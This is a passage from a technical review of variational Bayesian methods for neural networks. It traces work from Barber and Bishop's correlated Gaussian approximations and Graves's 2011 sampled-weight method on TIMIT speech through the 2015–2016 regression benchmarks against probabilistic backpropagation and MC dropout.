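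$$\bar\alpha=\frac{k}{|\bar w|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\,C},\qquad \bar\beta=\frac{N}{\text{expected total squared error}},$$

where $\bar w$ is the mean weight vector, $\mathrm{Tr}\,C$ is the sum of the weights' variances, and $N$ is the number of training cases. Like the 1993 method, this needs no validation set.

Ignoring correlations could reduce accuracy through its effect on the first update. In the two-weight example, the mean-field Gaussian has the correct means but makes each weight's variance too small. Using the exact posterior would raise the prior precision from 1 to 1.3, whereas using the mean-field Gaussian would raise it to 2.5. The stronger prior would then pull the weights further towards zero in the next round.

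In their 1998 book chapter *Ensemble learning in Bayesian neural networks*, Barber and Bishop emphasised another advantage of the method, a strict lower bound on the evidence. The Laplace approximation gives an estimate that may be too high or too low. A bound is useful for comparing networks of different sizes, although the comparison can mislead if the bound is much tighter for one network than for another.

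### The evidence from two problems

In the earlier two-parameter toy problem, fitting a diagonal Gaussian to the whole posterior cut the KL divergence from Laplace's 41 to 4.6, and adding the correlation removed only another 0.7. But for a Gaussian posterior, a gap of 0.7 would correspond to a correlation of nearly 0.9, and ignoring a correlation that strong would badly distort the error bars. The Laplace approximation also includes correlations and would be exact in the two-weight example, so it failed on the toy problem because it relied on the peak alone.

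The real test was Boston Housing, a standard dataset for predicting house prices from 13 measurements of each neighbourhood. Barber and Bishop trained a network of four hidden units on 128 cases and tested it on the other 378. They used a single vector in the covariance:

| Method | Mean squared error on the test set |
|---|---|
| Variational, diagonal plus one vector | 0.22 |
| Variational, diagonal | 0.28 |
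| Laplace | 0.33 |

Adding one vector reduced the error by 21% relative to the diagonal version. By the same rough estimate as for the peptide test, each average would vary by about 7% by chance, so the difference is probably not just due to the choice of test cases. But the paper reports only one split of the data, and a different training set or starting point could have changed the result. Each method also estimated its own prior and noise level, so part of the difference could come from regularisation.

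Barber and Bishop called the test "preliminary". It did not include an ordinary network with weight decay, so we cannot tell whether the Bayesian treatment helped. Nor did it include HMC, so we cannot tell how much accuracy the Gaussian still lost. A full covariance would have needed only 1,830 entries, but the paper gives no Boston result for it, or for two or more vectors. The test also measured only squared error, which does not assess uncertainty, although getting the uncertainty right is the clearest reason to model correlations.

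### Radial basis networks and mixtures of Gaussians

The same group at Aston University soon applied the approach to a network with easier integrals. In *Radial Basis Functions*, Barber and Schottky used hidden units whose response falls off as a Gaussian with the input's distance from a learned centre. Since a product of Gaussians is another Gaussian, every integral in the objective has a closed form as long as the widths of the units stay fixed.

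Barber and Schottky did look at error bars, but only by eye. They fitted six units to noisy samples of a one-dimensional function and plotted the predictions beside those from the Laplace approximation, whose error bars they judged "somewhat large". The problem was favourable because they had centred their prior for the noise precision on 200, the exact value for the true noise variance of 0.005. In a second demonstration, with 40 noisy points from a surface, their six-unit Bayesian network was more compact than a conventional network with a unit on every training point, but had about the same test error.

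Other researchers tried to go beyond a single Gaussian. Bishop, Lawrence and colleagues (1998), in *Approximating Posterior Distributions in Belief Networks using Mixtures*, studied networks of random binary units, where the unknowns are the states of the units rather than the weights. They found the approximation improved steadily as they combined more mean-field distributions. Neil Lawrence, Bishop's PhD student, then applied the idea to weights in *A Variational Bayesian Committee of Neural Networks* (1999), which approximated the weight posterior with a mixture of Gaussians and tested it on a toy problem and two real datasets. Lawrence and Azzouzi (2001), in *The Structure of Neural Network Posteriors*, used such mixtures to explore the shape of the posterior.

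A mixture can cover several separate solutions, or follow a curved ridge with a chain of Gaussians, but it can improve the objective only by a limited amount. Its free energy is the weighted average of its components' free energies, minus the information that a sampled weight vector gives about which component it came from. With $M$ components, that information cannot exceed $\log M$, so five Gaussians can beat the best single one by at most 1.6 nats. The optimiser can achieve this gain by covering equivalent copies of one solution, which leaves the predictions unchanged.

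Lawrence wrote software for both the single Gaussian and the mixtures in 1998 and 1999, but released it only in 2007, after someone asked for it. Until then, anyone who wanted to try the method had to derive and program the integrals from the papers. The release page, *Variational Learning in Neural Networks* (2007), says that each demonstration takes a few hours to run, and that Lawrence had not managed to reproduce exactly the original technical report's results for one dataset.

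### Why the method did not spread

Bayesian neural networks had many users in these years. Titterington's (2004) review, *Bayesian Methods for Neural Networks and Related Models*, called the work of MacKay and Neal "highly influential" and listed applications of MacKay's Laplace-based framework to finance, papermaking and image classification. Variational inference was also popular. The review cited its use in about a dozen kinds of model, but for feed-forward networks it cited only work by Hinton and van Camp and by Barber and Bishop.

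Graves wrote in 2011 that variational inference for neural networks had still "not seen widespread use", and blamed the difficulty of the integrals, which were complicated for even the simplest networks and usually had no exact solution for more complex ones. This explanation suited Graves, who was introducing a method that avoided these integrals, but others described a similar problem. Honkela, Raiko and colleagues (2010) observed that most variational work concentrated on models where the prior and likelihood fit together so that each update has a simple formula. Models outside this family, which include neural networks with S-shaped units, had received "far less attention". *Unsupervised Variational Bayesian Learning of Nonlinear Models* was one exception. In it, Honkela and Valpola used networks to explain data through hidden causes, and approximated each hidden unit's response by a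 straight line fitted over the range of its uncertain input.

Gaussians with correlations were also "much less popular" than independent distributions because their covariance matrices had so many parameters, as Opper and Archambeau explained in *The Variational Gaussian Approximation Revisited* (2009). They showed that the number of parameters needed grows only in proportion to the number of unknowns when the prior is Gaussian and each observation depends on a single unknown. That doesn't help with a neural network, where every observation depends on many weights.

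Barber later applied the method to simpler models. *Concave Gaussian Variational Approximations for Inference in Large-Scale Bayesian Linear Models* (2011) showed that the variational bound is concave for a large class of linear models, so an optimiser cannot get stuck at a poor local solution. Challis and Barber (2013), in *Gaussian Kullback-Leibler Approximate Inference*, used restricted covariances to apply the method to larger problems. In these models each observation depends on only one weighted sum of the parameters, so one-dimensional integrals are enough without any pairing of hidden units. Neural networks have neither this structure nor a concave bound.

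Gaussian processes offered another way to avoid integrating over weights, by putting a probability distribution directly on functions. Williams (1995), also from the Aston group, recommended them in *Regression with Gaussian Processes* because they allow exact Bayesian predictions, whereas neural networks require approximations or Monte Carlo sampling. Barber and Williams gave much the same reason for using them in classification in *Gaussian Processes for Bayesian Classification via Hybrid Monte Carlo*. Neal's work added a theoretical argument. He had shown that many Bayesian networks turn into Gaussian processes as the number of hidden units goes to infinity, and he argued that real problems give no reason to keep that number small. Williams called this argument "compelling" in *Computing with infinite networks*.

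For regression with a few hundred training cases, a Gaussian process therefore gave exact answers, while the variational method took hours to compute approximate ones. None of these papers says that Gaussian processes displaced variational networks, but they show that researchers in Barber and Bishop's own group had an attractive alternative. The computation for exact Gaussian process prediction grows with the cube of the number of training cases, so this alternative mattered most on small datasets like Boston Housing. Large networks still needed a way to train without exact integrals. Graves provided one by sampling the weights at random, but his method treated them as independent again.

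## How did Graves extend the method to large networks in 2011?

Earlier variational methods relied on exact integrals, which limited them to networks with one hidden layer and a linear output. Graves wanted to train deep recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry information forward, and nobody could derive the integrals for those. He decided to "forget about analytical solutions" and estimate the average error by sampling, which he summed up on a conference poster as "we approximate the variational approximation". During training, the method draws a set of weights from the approximate posterior, runs the network with them, and uses the resulting error as the estimate.

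Graves replaced an intractable integral over the posterior with an intractable integral over its approximation, which he admitted "may seem perverse". This helps because it is easy to draw samples from a Gaussian but very hard to find probable weights under the exact posterior. Sampling requires only that backpropagation can compute the gradient of the log-loss, which rules out some models, such as restricted Boltzmann machines, but allows most neural networks. To keep the method simple, Graves returned to the mean-field Gaussian of 1993.

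### One training step

Training has to adjust the mean $\mu_i$ and variance $\sigma_i^2$ of every weight. Two identities for Gaussian averages, which Graves took from Opper and Archambeau, express the gradients for both as averages over sampled weights. If $L$ is the negative log-probability that the network gives to the correct output for one training case, then

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}_q[L]}{\partial\mu_i}=\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}\right],\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}_q[L]}{\partial\sigma_i^2}=\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w_i^2}\right]\approx\frac12\,\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}\right)^{2}\right].$$

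The formula for the mean is exact. The formula for the variance uses the second derivative of the error, because noise in a weight raises the average error when the error curves upwards around that weight. Ordinary backpropagation doesn't supply second derivatives, so Graves substituted the square of the first derivative. The substitution is exact only if the network models the data perfectly, and he expected it to become more accurate as the error fell.

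With $B$ training sequences, $W$ weights and a prior $N(\mu_p,\sigma_p^2)$ shared by all the weights, one step goes as follows:

1. Sample every weight, $w_i=\mu_i+\sigma_i\epsilon_i$, where $\epsilon_i$ is standard Gaussian noise.
2. Run the network on one training sequence with these weights, and backpropagate to get the gradient $g_i=\partial L/\partial w_i$.
3. Move each mean a small distance against the gradient $\;g_i+\dfrac{1}{B}\,\dfrac{\mu_i-\mu_p}{\sigma_p^2}$.
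4. Move each variance a small distance against the gradient $\;\dfrac{g_i^2}{2}+\dfrac{1}{2B}\left(\dfrac{1}{\sigma_p^2}-\dfrac{1}{\sigma_i^2}\right)$.
5. Reset the prior to its best value for the current weights, $\;\mu_p=\dfrac1W\sum_i\mu_i\;$ and $\;\sigma_p^2=\dfrac1W\sum_i\big[\sigma_i^2+(\mu_i-\mu_p)^2\big]$.

The factor $1/B$ divides the complexity term equally among the sequences. Graves adjusted the standard deviations instead of the variances, which guarantees that the variances stay positive. One sample per training case was usually enough for a large dataset, though he found that more samples sometimes improved the results substantially.

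Setting the variance gradient to zero over the whole training set shows where the variances settle:

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}=\frac{1}{\sigma_p^2}+\sum_{\text{training cases}}\mathbb{E}_q\big[g_i^2\big].$$

The precision of a weight is the prior precision plus a contribution from the data, as in the earlier example with one weight and four observations. Suppose the prior has a standard deviation of 0.1, or a precision of 100. If the squared gradients for a weight add up to 300, its precision rises to 400 and its standard deviation falls to 0.05. If its mean is 0.1 away from the prior mean, describing the weight takes 1.2 bits. A weight that has no effect on the error keeps the prior's mean and standard deviation, so describing it takes no bits.

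### Transcribing speech

Graves tested the method on TIMIT, a standard set of recordings of people reading English sentences, with hand-made phonetic transcriptions. The task was to turn each recording into a sequence of phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, drawn from a set of 39. The phoneme error rate is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the network's transcription, as a percentage of the length of the correct one.

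The network came from earlier work on handwriting recognition and treated a spectrogram, a picture of the sound's energy at each frequency and time, like an image of handwriting. It had 15 layers, 1,306 units and 139,536 weights, about 268 times as many weights as Hinton and van Camp's peptide network. Graves trained the same network with ten combinations of prior and posterior, including these six:

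| Training method | Training utterances | Passes through the data | Phoneme error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on squared weights (weight decay) | 3,512 | 59 | 27.4 |
| Maximum likelihood, no penalty | 3,512 | 44 | 27.1 |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 3,512 | 545 | 26.0 |
| Fixed weight noise | 3,512 | 220 | 25.4 |
| Fixed weight noise with an adaptive prior | 3,696 | 260 | 24.7 |
| Full method: adaptive noise and prior | 3,696 | 384 | 23.8 |

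Graves showed that weight noise, an established technique, is a special case of his method with fixed variances and a uniform prior, so the effect of each added component can be measured separately. Adding fixed noise to maximum likelihood training lowered the error by 1.7 points. Learning the mean and variance of a Gaussian prior lowered it by another 0.7, and learning a separate variance for each weight lowered it by a further 0.9.

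Learning the width of the prior worked only when the weights were noisy. When Graves gave each weight a single value and let training set the width of the prior, the error rose to 35.1% with a Gaussian prior and 49.0% with a prior that penalises absolute values. The Gaussian prior's variance shrank to about 0.003, compared with 0.1 for the best fixed prior. Without noise, the penalty falls without limit as the weights and the prior shrink together towards a single point. Noisy weights prevent this because the penalty is then a KL divergence, which cannot fall below zero, and because the reset rule never makes the prior's variance smaller than the average variance of the weights.

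### A compression ratio of 0.286

Graves also measured how well the network compressed the training transcriptions. A code that treats all 39 phonemes as equally likely needs $\log_2 39\approx5.3$ bits per phoneme. The full method had a compression ratio of 0.286, so sending both the weights and the errors took about 1.5 bits per phoneme. With fixed noise and an adaptive prior, the ratio was 0.542, or about 2.9 bits. Learning the variances almost halved the description length, but lowered the test error by less than one percentage point.

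Each weight took 0.53 bits to encode on average, or about 74,000 bits for the whole network. Graves (2012), in *Sequence Transduction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, puts the number of phoneme labels in the training set at around 150,000. The weights therefore account for about half a bit of the 1.5 bits per phoneme, and the errors for about one bit.

On TIMIT, unlike in the 1993 peptide experiment, ignoring the inputs would not have given the shortest description. A model that knew only how common each phoneme was would need about 4.6 bits per phoneme, three times as many as the trained network. The amount of data probably explains much of the difference between the two experiments. TIMIT has roughly one label per weight, whereas the peptide network had five weights per training case. Using the sound also saved more than three bits per TIMIT label, which helped offset the bits needed to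 describe the weights.

Graves used compression to argue that the method needs no validation set. If the network and its errors together take far fewer bits to encode than the transcriptions, the network can't simply have memorised them, so it should do well on new data. In his experiments, as long as the network was compressing the data substantially, reducing the total description length did not increase the error loss on the test set. Maximum likelihood training overfitted, and so did training with fixed weight noise, though much more slowly. Both needed early stopping. The full method didn't overfit, but it took almost nine times as many passes through the training data as maximum likelihood, and its error curves were noisier.

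### Pruning

The fitted Gaussians also indicate which weights the network can do without. Removing a weight amounts to fixing it at zero, which should do little harm if zero is a probable value for it. Graves removed every weight for which

$$\frac{|\mu_i|}{\sigma_i}<\lambda,$$

and suggested that $\lambda$ could safely go up to about 0.83, beyond which zero becomes less probable than a typical sample from the weight's Gaussian. He pruned the network trained with the full method at several thresholds, then retrained what was left:

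| Threshold $\lambda$ | Weights kept | Error before retraining (%) | Error after retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 23.8 | – |
| 0.05 | 45.2% | 23.9 | 23.5 |
| 0.1 | 37.9% | 23.9 | 23.3 |
| 0.2 | 30.9% | 23.9 | 23.7 |
| 0.5 | 22.3% | 24.0 | 23.3 |
| 1 | 16.3% | 24.5 | 24.1 |
| 2 | 11.5% | 28.0 | 24.5 |

Removing more than three quarters of the network's weights had almost no effect on its error, which rose sharply only when the threshold was well beyond the suggested limit. At $\lambda=0.5$ the remaining 31,120 weights required 2.2 bits each, or about 69,000 bits in total, nearly as many as all 139,536 weights had required before, so almost all the information was in a small share of the network. More than half of the original weights had means within a twentieth of a standard deviation of zero.

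The number of bits needed to encode each weight also indicates how useful that weight was. In the speech network, weights that handled relationships between neighbouring frequency bands needed few bits, which suggested to Graves that those relationships mattered less than relationships over time. The poster shows a small network trained on images of handwritten digits, in which some hidden units had input and output weights that needed few bits because the units were not being used at all. Graves presented this as a sensible simplification, although it can also result from a fault in variational training.

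Retraining the pruned networks brought the error down to 23.3% at two of the thresholds. Graves suggested that removing weights reduces the noise in the gradient estimates, because training no longer samples them. But the error after retraining doesn't vary smoothly with the threshold, and 23.3% is the best of several results on the test set, so the pruning results are better evidence that most of the weights were unnecessary than that removing them improves accuracy.

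### How far the speech results can be trusted

The networks with Gaussian priors and posteriors were trained on all 3,696 utterances, while for the others 184 were held out as a validation set for early stopping. The 0.7-point gain from the adaptive prior therefore includes the effect of 5% more data. Being able to train on that extra data is a real advantage of a method that needs no validation set, but someone using fixed noise could also do so by finding a good stopping point on the validation set and then retraining on all the utterances.

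The differences between methods could also partly be due to chance, because the paper reports one result for each method and no spread across runs. Two other papers on TIMIT give an idea of how large that spread might be. Fernández, Graves and Schmidhuber (2008), in *Phoneme recognition in TIMIT with BLSTM-CTC*, trained a simpler recurrent network ten times and reported a standard error of 0.20 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.6 between runs. Graves, Jaitly and Mohamed (2013), in *Hybrid Speech Recognition with Deep Bidirectional LSTM*, ran each of several networks four times and found standard deviations between 0.13 and 0.35.

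If the standard deviation in 2011 was 0.6, two single runs would typically differ by about 0.9, the same as the gain from learning the variances. If it was 0.25, that gain would be about two and a half times the typical difference. The total improvement of 3.3 points over maximum likelihood looks reliable in either case. There is much weaker evidence for the benefit of learning a separate variance for each weight, which is what makes this a fitted posterior instead of plain noise.

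Maximum likelihood was also a fairly weak baseline. Fernández and colleagues had reached an average error of 24.6% three years earlier by adding noise to the inputs of an ordinary recurrent network, so the full method improved on existing practice by closer to 0.8 points than 3.3. The best published result by then was 20.5%, which Dahl, Ranzato and colleagues had obtained in 2010, in *Phone Recognition with the Mean-Covariance Restricted Boltzmann Machine*, with a deep belief network, a type of network that first learns the structure of the audio without labels. Their system also used a language model, which recorded how often one phoneme follows another. Such knowledge can lower error considerably. In his 2012 paper, Graves reduced a recurrent network's error from 25.5% to 23.2% by adding a second network that predicted each phoneme from the ones before it. The gap between 23.8% and 20.5%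 is therefore a poor guide to the quality of the variational approximation.

Graves reported no test of the network's uncertainty estimates, which is the most important omission for a method of Bayesian inference. He wrote that a prediction should ideally average over weights drawn from the approximate posterior, but he recommended using only the most probable weights because this "appears to work well in practice". For a Gaussian, these are the means, so the variances influenced training and pruning but had no direct role in prediction. The network still gave probabilities for phonemes, and Graves plotted the error cost on the test set during training for four of the networks. But that cost reflects accuracy as well as confidence, and he reported neither a calibration check nor a comparison between averaged predictions and those from the most probable weights.

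The results are more convincing if we judge the method as a regulariser. It trained a 15-layer recurrent network, far more than the earlier exact calculations could handle, and reached a lower error than any alternative Graves tried on the same network. It did so without early stopping. The method also works with any model that has a differentiable log-loss.

### What Graves did with it next

In his next papers on speech, Graves went back to fixed weight noise with early stopping. Graves, Mohamed and Hinton (2013), in *Speech Recognition with Deep Recurrent Neural Networks*, used it to reach an error of 17.7% on TIMIT, well below the deep belief network's 20.5%. When Graves, Jaitly and Mohamed repeated part of that work, fixed noise lowered the average error of a network with 6.8 million weights from 21.6% to 18.6%. A single noise level chosen by hand was evidently enough for a large gain,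 but neither paper reports a result for learned variances, so we don't know whether they would have helped.

Graves (2013), in *Generating Sequences With Recurrent Neural Networks*, compared fixed and adaptive noise on a network with 4.3 million weights that predicted the next character of newspaper text. It needed 1.32 bits per character on the test set without regularisation, 1.27 with fixed noise and 1.26 with adaptive noise. For a version with 54 million weights that predicted whole words, adaptive noise was "prohibitively slow", so Graves used only fixed noise. Graves trained even the smaller network first without noise, then with fixed noise, and finally with adaptive noise, because this was considerably faster than regularising from the start.

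Adaptive noise was more useful for handwriting, where a network with 3.4 million weights predicted a probability distribution for the next movement of the pen. Fixed noise was ineffective, and Graves thought this was probably because it stopped the output layer from using precise weights. Adaptive noise improved the log-probability of a held-out line of handwriting by an average of 16.7 nats over the unregularised network. In a related network that also received the text to be written, the improvement was 31.3 nats. The squared error stayed the same in both cases, so the gains came from better probabilities, not from more accurate central predictions. A line contains about 700 pen movements, so the gain per movement was only a few hundredths of a nat. Graves measured these gains on the same validation data he used for early stopping, having added the test set to the training data.

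## How accurate was Graves's method in the comparisons of 2015 and 2016?

Graves tested his method mainly on speech and reported nothing about the quality of its uncertainty estimates. Hernández-Lobato and Adams (2015) introduced a competing method in *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks*. They ran Graves's method on ordinary regression problems, measured test log-likelihood as well as error, and found that it "performs rather poorly". Gal and Ghahramani reprinted the figures when they introduced their own competing method, and these results contributed greatly to the poor reputation of Graves's method.

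### Ten regression datasets

Hernández-Lobato and Adams used ten public datasets, including the Boston house prices that Barber and Bishop had used. Each network had one hidden layer of 50 units, or 100 for the two largest datasets. They held out a random 10% of the cases for testing and trained each network for 40 passes over the rest, updating the weights after each case. They used 20 random splits for most datasets, five for the protein data and one for the largest dataset.

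For Graves's method and for ordinary backpropagation, an automatic search tried 30 combinations of settings on each split, such as the learning rate, and kept the one that did best on a validation set. Their own method, probabilistic backpropagation (PBP), has no such settings to tune. The table lists seven of the datasets in order of size:

| Dataset | Cases | RMSE, Graves | RMSE, ordinary | RMSE, PBP | Log-likelihood, Graves | Log-likelihood, PBP |
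|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 308 | 6.89 | 1.18 | 1.02 | −3.44 | −1.63 |
| Boston | 506 | 4.32 | 3.23 | 3.01 | −2.90 | −2.57 |
| Energy | 768 | 2.65 | 1.10 | 1.80 | −2.39 | −2.04 |
| Wine | 1,599 | 0.646 | 0.645 | 0.635 | −0.98 | −0.97 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | 8,192 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.098 | 0.897 | 0.896 |
| Protein | 45,730 | 4.84 | 4.54 | 4.73 | −2.99 | −2.97 |
| Year of a song | 515,345 | 9.03 | 8.93 | 8.88 | −3.62 | −3.60 |

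Graves's method had a higher error than ordinary backpropagation on all ten datasets, but the gap varied widely. Its error was nearly six times as high on yacht and 2.4 times as high on energy, but only 9% higher on kin8nm, 7% higher on protein and 1% higher on the song data. Dataset size doesn't fully explain the variation. The gap was negligible on the fairly small wine dataset, while on a naval dataset with 11,934 cases, Graves's method had an error of 0.005 against 0.001 for backpropagation. PBP did slightly worse than either on the naval data.

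Hernández-Lobato and Adams blamed noise from sampling both the weights and the data, and expected this to hurt most on large datasets, where there is time for only a few passes. Their results mostly show the reverse. One likely reason is that 40 passes over a small dataset give very few updates, about 11,000 for yacht compared with 1.6 million for protein. The error of Graves's method on yacht also varied widely between splits. Its standard error of 0.67 implies a standard deviation of about 3, four times the figure for backpropagation. The small number of updates and the wide variation suggest that training often stopped well short of the best available Gaussian.

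The log-likelihoods look bad too, but mostly because the predictions were inaccurate, not because they were overconfident. If a method has an RMSE of $r$ and always forecasts a Gaussian with standard deviation $r$, its average log-likelihood is

$$-\log r-\tfrac12\log(2\pi)-\tfrac12\approx-\log r-1.42.$$

For energy, $r=2.646$ gives $-2.39$, which matches the score of Graves's method. On eight of the ten datasets, its score is within 0.03 of this formula. Its error bars were therefore about the right width on average for the size of its errors. But error bars of constant width would have scored about as well, so the benchmark provides no evidence that the method could distinguish reliable predictions from unreliable ones.

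The method also looked very slow. It took 954 seconds per split on the yacht data, compared with 12 for PBP, and 39 hours on the song data, compared with less than two for PBP. Most of that time went to searching over settings. Dividing the song figure by 31 training runs gives roughly 4,600 seconds per run, less than the 6,119 seconds PBP took.

### How probabilistic backpropagation works

PBP also gives every weight an independent Gaussian, with mean $m$ and variance $v$, but it doesn't sample them. For each training case, it passes means and variances forward through the network. The exact distribution of a hidden unit's output isn't Gaussian, so PBP substitutes a Gaussian with the same mean and variance and treats the units as independent. This approximation lets it continue past the first hidden layer, where Hinton and van Camp's exact calculation had to stop. The forward pass ends with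 $Z$, the approximate probability density of the correct answer. PBP then uses backpropagation to find $g_m$ and $g_v$, the gradients of $\log Z$ with respect to a weight's mean and variance, and updates that weight's Gaussian:

$$m\;\leftarrow\;m+v\,g_m,\qquad v\;\leftarrow\;v-v^2\,(g_m^2-2g_v).$$

If $Z$ were exact, the new Gaussian would have the same mean and variance as the distribution that Bayes' rule gives for that weight after one more case. The variance also takes the place of a learning rate, so a weight moves more when it is more uncertain.

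In the earlier example with a single weight, a prior of $N(0,1)$ and noise variance 1, a first observation of 1 gives gradients of 0.5 and $-0.125$. The update produces $N(0.5,\,0.5)$, the exact posterior. After four such observations PBP reaches $N(0.8,\,0.2)$, which is also exact. But a second pass counts the same four observations as new evidence, and after 40 passes the variance would be 0.006 instead of 0.2. Hernández-Lobato and Adams acknowledge that too many passes make the variances too small. So PBP's better scores don't prove that it was closer to the exact posterior.

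The comparisons do show that the assumption of independent weights can't by itself explain why Graves's method did so badly on the yacht and energy datasets, because PBP makes the same assumption and did better. PBP fits its Gaussians differently. It avoids the noise of sampled weights, and each of its updates minimises the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the updated posterior to the Gaussian. This direction penalises a Gaussian that leaves out probable weights. The independence assumption may still have made both methods less accurate.

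### A check against Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hernández-Lobato and Adams also compared the methods on a toy problem where they could approximate the exact posterior with 30,000 HMC samples. They drew 20 inputs at random between −4 and 4, set each target to $x^3$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 3, and fitted a network with 100 hidden units. In their plots, the predictions from PBP and ordinary backpropagation were much closer to the HMC predictions than those from Graves's method.

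Backpropagation has no distribution over weights, so the fact that it did well suggests that the variational method's central predictions were wrong, as well as its error bars. Training was again very short, since 40 passes over 20 points give only 800 updates if the weights changed after every point, as in the main experiments. The plots are therefore weak evidence about how well a fully trained mean-field Gaussian would match HMC.

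Hernández-Lobato and Adams also tested whether the uncertainty estimates were useful for choosing training data. They started with 20 training cases and added nine more, each time choosing the input with the largest predictive variance. On the Boston data, PBP's error was 5.48 when they chose cases this way and 6.72 when they added them at random. With HMC, the errors were 5.16 and 5.75. They didn't include Graves's method, so the experiment doesn't show whether his variances would have been useful in the same way.

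### Dropout as variational inference

Dropout is a common way to prevent overfitting. At each training step it sets a random selection of units to zero, so the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Gal and Ghahramani showed that this can be read as variational inference. Setting a unit to zero has the same effect as setting all its outgoing weights to zero, so dropout amounts to sampling weights from an approximate posterior in which each unit's outgoing weights are either all zero or all at their trained values. The usual training loss then estimates the error cost from one sample, and weight decay approximates the complexity cost.

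Gal and Ghahramani left dropout on after training, when it is normally turned off. They ran the network many times on the same input and averaged the outputs, and called this MC dropout (for Monte Carlo). The predictive variance is the variance of the outputs plus the noise variance. For example, suppose a unit has an output of 1 and an outgoing weight of 2, and dropout removes it with probability 0.1. Its contribution to the network's output has a mean of 1.8 and a variance of 0.36.

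The table in the 2016 comparison repeats the 2015 figures for Graves's method and PBP, apart from a copying error on one dataset, and adds results for dropout. Dropout had the lowest or joint lowest error on every dataset except yacht, and the highest log-likelihood on all ten.

However, a check that Gal and Ghahramani ran on the Boston data suggests that dropout itself contributed little to its lead over Graves's method. The RMSE was 4.32 for Graves's method and 2.97 with dropout. When Gal and Ghahramani set the dropout probability to zero, which leaves an ordinary network with weight decay, the RMSE was 3.07, so more than 90% of the improvement remained. About 70% of the improvement in log-likelihood also remained, with scores of −2.90 for Graves's method, −2.59 without dropout and −2.46 with it. Gal and Ghahramani used a newer optimiser, Adam, and trained for longer.

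### Was the comparison fair?

Gal and Ghahramani searched for good settings using 40 passes, as in 2015, but then trained the final networks for ten times as long, because dropout "takes longer to converge". They justified this by saying that their total running time was similar to PBP's. That is a reasonable way to compare the methods' practical running time, but the figures for Graves's method in the same table came from training for only 40 passes.

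Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal (2018), in *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning*, measured how much training time matters on this benchmark. They trained dropout networks for 4,000 passes, first with settings chosen much as before, and then with the noise level and dropout probability tuned more carefully on a validation set. The table gives the RMSE in each case, next to the earlier results:

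| Dataset | Graves, 40 passes | PBP, 40 passes | Dropout, 400 passes | Dropout, 4,000 passes | Dropout, 4,000 passes, further tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yacht | 6.89 | 1.02 | 1.11 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Boston | 4.32 | 3.01 | 2.97 | 2.83 | 2.90 |
| Energy | 2.65 | 1.80 | 1.66 | 1.08 | 0.54 |
| Protein | 4.84 | 4.73 | 4.36 | 4.27 | 4.27 |

Longer training cut dropout's error by more than a third on yacht and energy but by only 2% on protein. Short runs were therefore most misleading on yacht and energy, the datasets on which Graves's method had looked worst.

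Mukhoti and colleagues examined newer methods whose inventors had trained them to convergence but compared them with dropout results from short runs. Several lost their advantage once dropout had the same training time. Gal was defending dropout, his own method, but the argument applies equally to Graves's. Mukhoti and colleagues note that at least one later paper had compared a fully trained method with the 2015 variational figures. They did not retrain Graves's method, but a one-layer mean-field network in *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression* (2019) reached 0.50 on energy and 0.73 on yacht.

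The 40-pass limit applied equally to ordinary backpropagation, which had the same number of trials to find good settings and did better in every comparison. The results suggest that Graves's method learned slowly and unreliably when training was short. That is a real defect in a method meant to be practical, but it doesn't establish how accurate the method could be with enough training.

Even in 2016 there was evidence that mean-field Gaussians could do well on such problems. *Deep Gaussian Processes for Regression using Approximate Expectation Propagation* (Bui, Li and colleagues, 2016) compared six approximate Bayesian methods for training neural networks. According to *A Systematic Comparison of Bayesian Deep Learning Robustness in Diabetic Retinopathy Tasks* (2019), HMC and mean-field variational inference with the reparameterised gradient ranked highest of the six. The reparameterised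 gradient is an unbiased alternative to Graves's way of estimating gradients.

The 2019 paper also objects that the benchmark favours methods that suit tiny models, because nearly all of its datasets have between 4 and 16 inputs and the standard network has a single hidden layer of 50 units. Graves had designed his method for large models. Hernández-Lobato and Adams repeated their experiment with up to four hidden layers, but only with backpropagation and PBP, not Graves's method. Backpropagation's error on the energy dataset fell from 1.19 with one layer to 0.63 with three.

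### Does dropout measure uncertainty?

Dropout's high log-likelihoods don't show whether it approximates the posterior well. In 2016 Ian Osband objected that dropout's distribution over weights does not narrow as data accumulate, whereas Graves's does. *Pushing the bounds of dropout* (Melis, Blundell and colleagues, 2018) repeats the point. In Graves's method, each new case adds to the precision of the weights. But with a fixed dropout probability of 0.1, a weight with trained value $m$ has a mean of $0.9m$ and a standard deviation of $0.3m$, so the standard deviation remains a third of the mean however many cases the network has seen.

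Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer gave a short proof of the objection in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Dropout training minimises an average loss over the data plus a penalty on the weights. Duplicating every training case leaves the average unchanged, so the same weights remain optimal and the predictive distribution does not change. But for the single weight with four observations, duplicating the data should reduce the posterior variance from 0.2 to 0.11.

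The proof assumes that the penalty stays fixed, and Osband and colleagues call it "somewhat contrived". In Gal and Ghahramani's version, the penalty shrinks as the dataset grows, so the trained weights would change somewhat. But the dropout probability would still not respond to the data, which is the main point of the objection.

Gal answered that users should fit the dropout probability to the data. In *Deep Insights*, a chapter of his 2016 thesis, he proved that for linear regression the best probability falls to zero as the amount of data grows without limit, so the approximate posterior does shrink to a point. For a deeper network, he reported mixed results from choosing the probability by the variational objective. At one assumed noise level, a dropout probability of 0.5 scored better than no dropout on the objective but worse on test log-likelihood.

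Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017) went further in *Concrete Dropout*, calling the fixed dropout probability a "degeneracy" for representing uncertainty. They replaced the on-or-off choice for each unit with a continuous approximation so that gradient-based training could learn the probability. On data from a noisy straight line, the learned probabilities fell from nearly 0.5 with 10 points to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the model's uncertainty about the line also fell. Osband and colleagues accept that learning the probability improves the approximation, but point out that it doesn't guarantee how quickly the uncertainty shrinks or how far it remains from the exact Bayesian answer.

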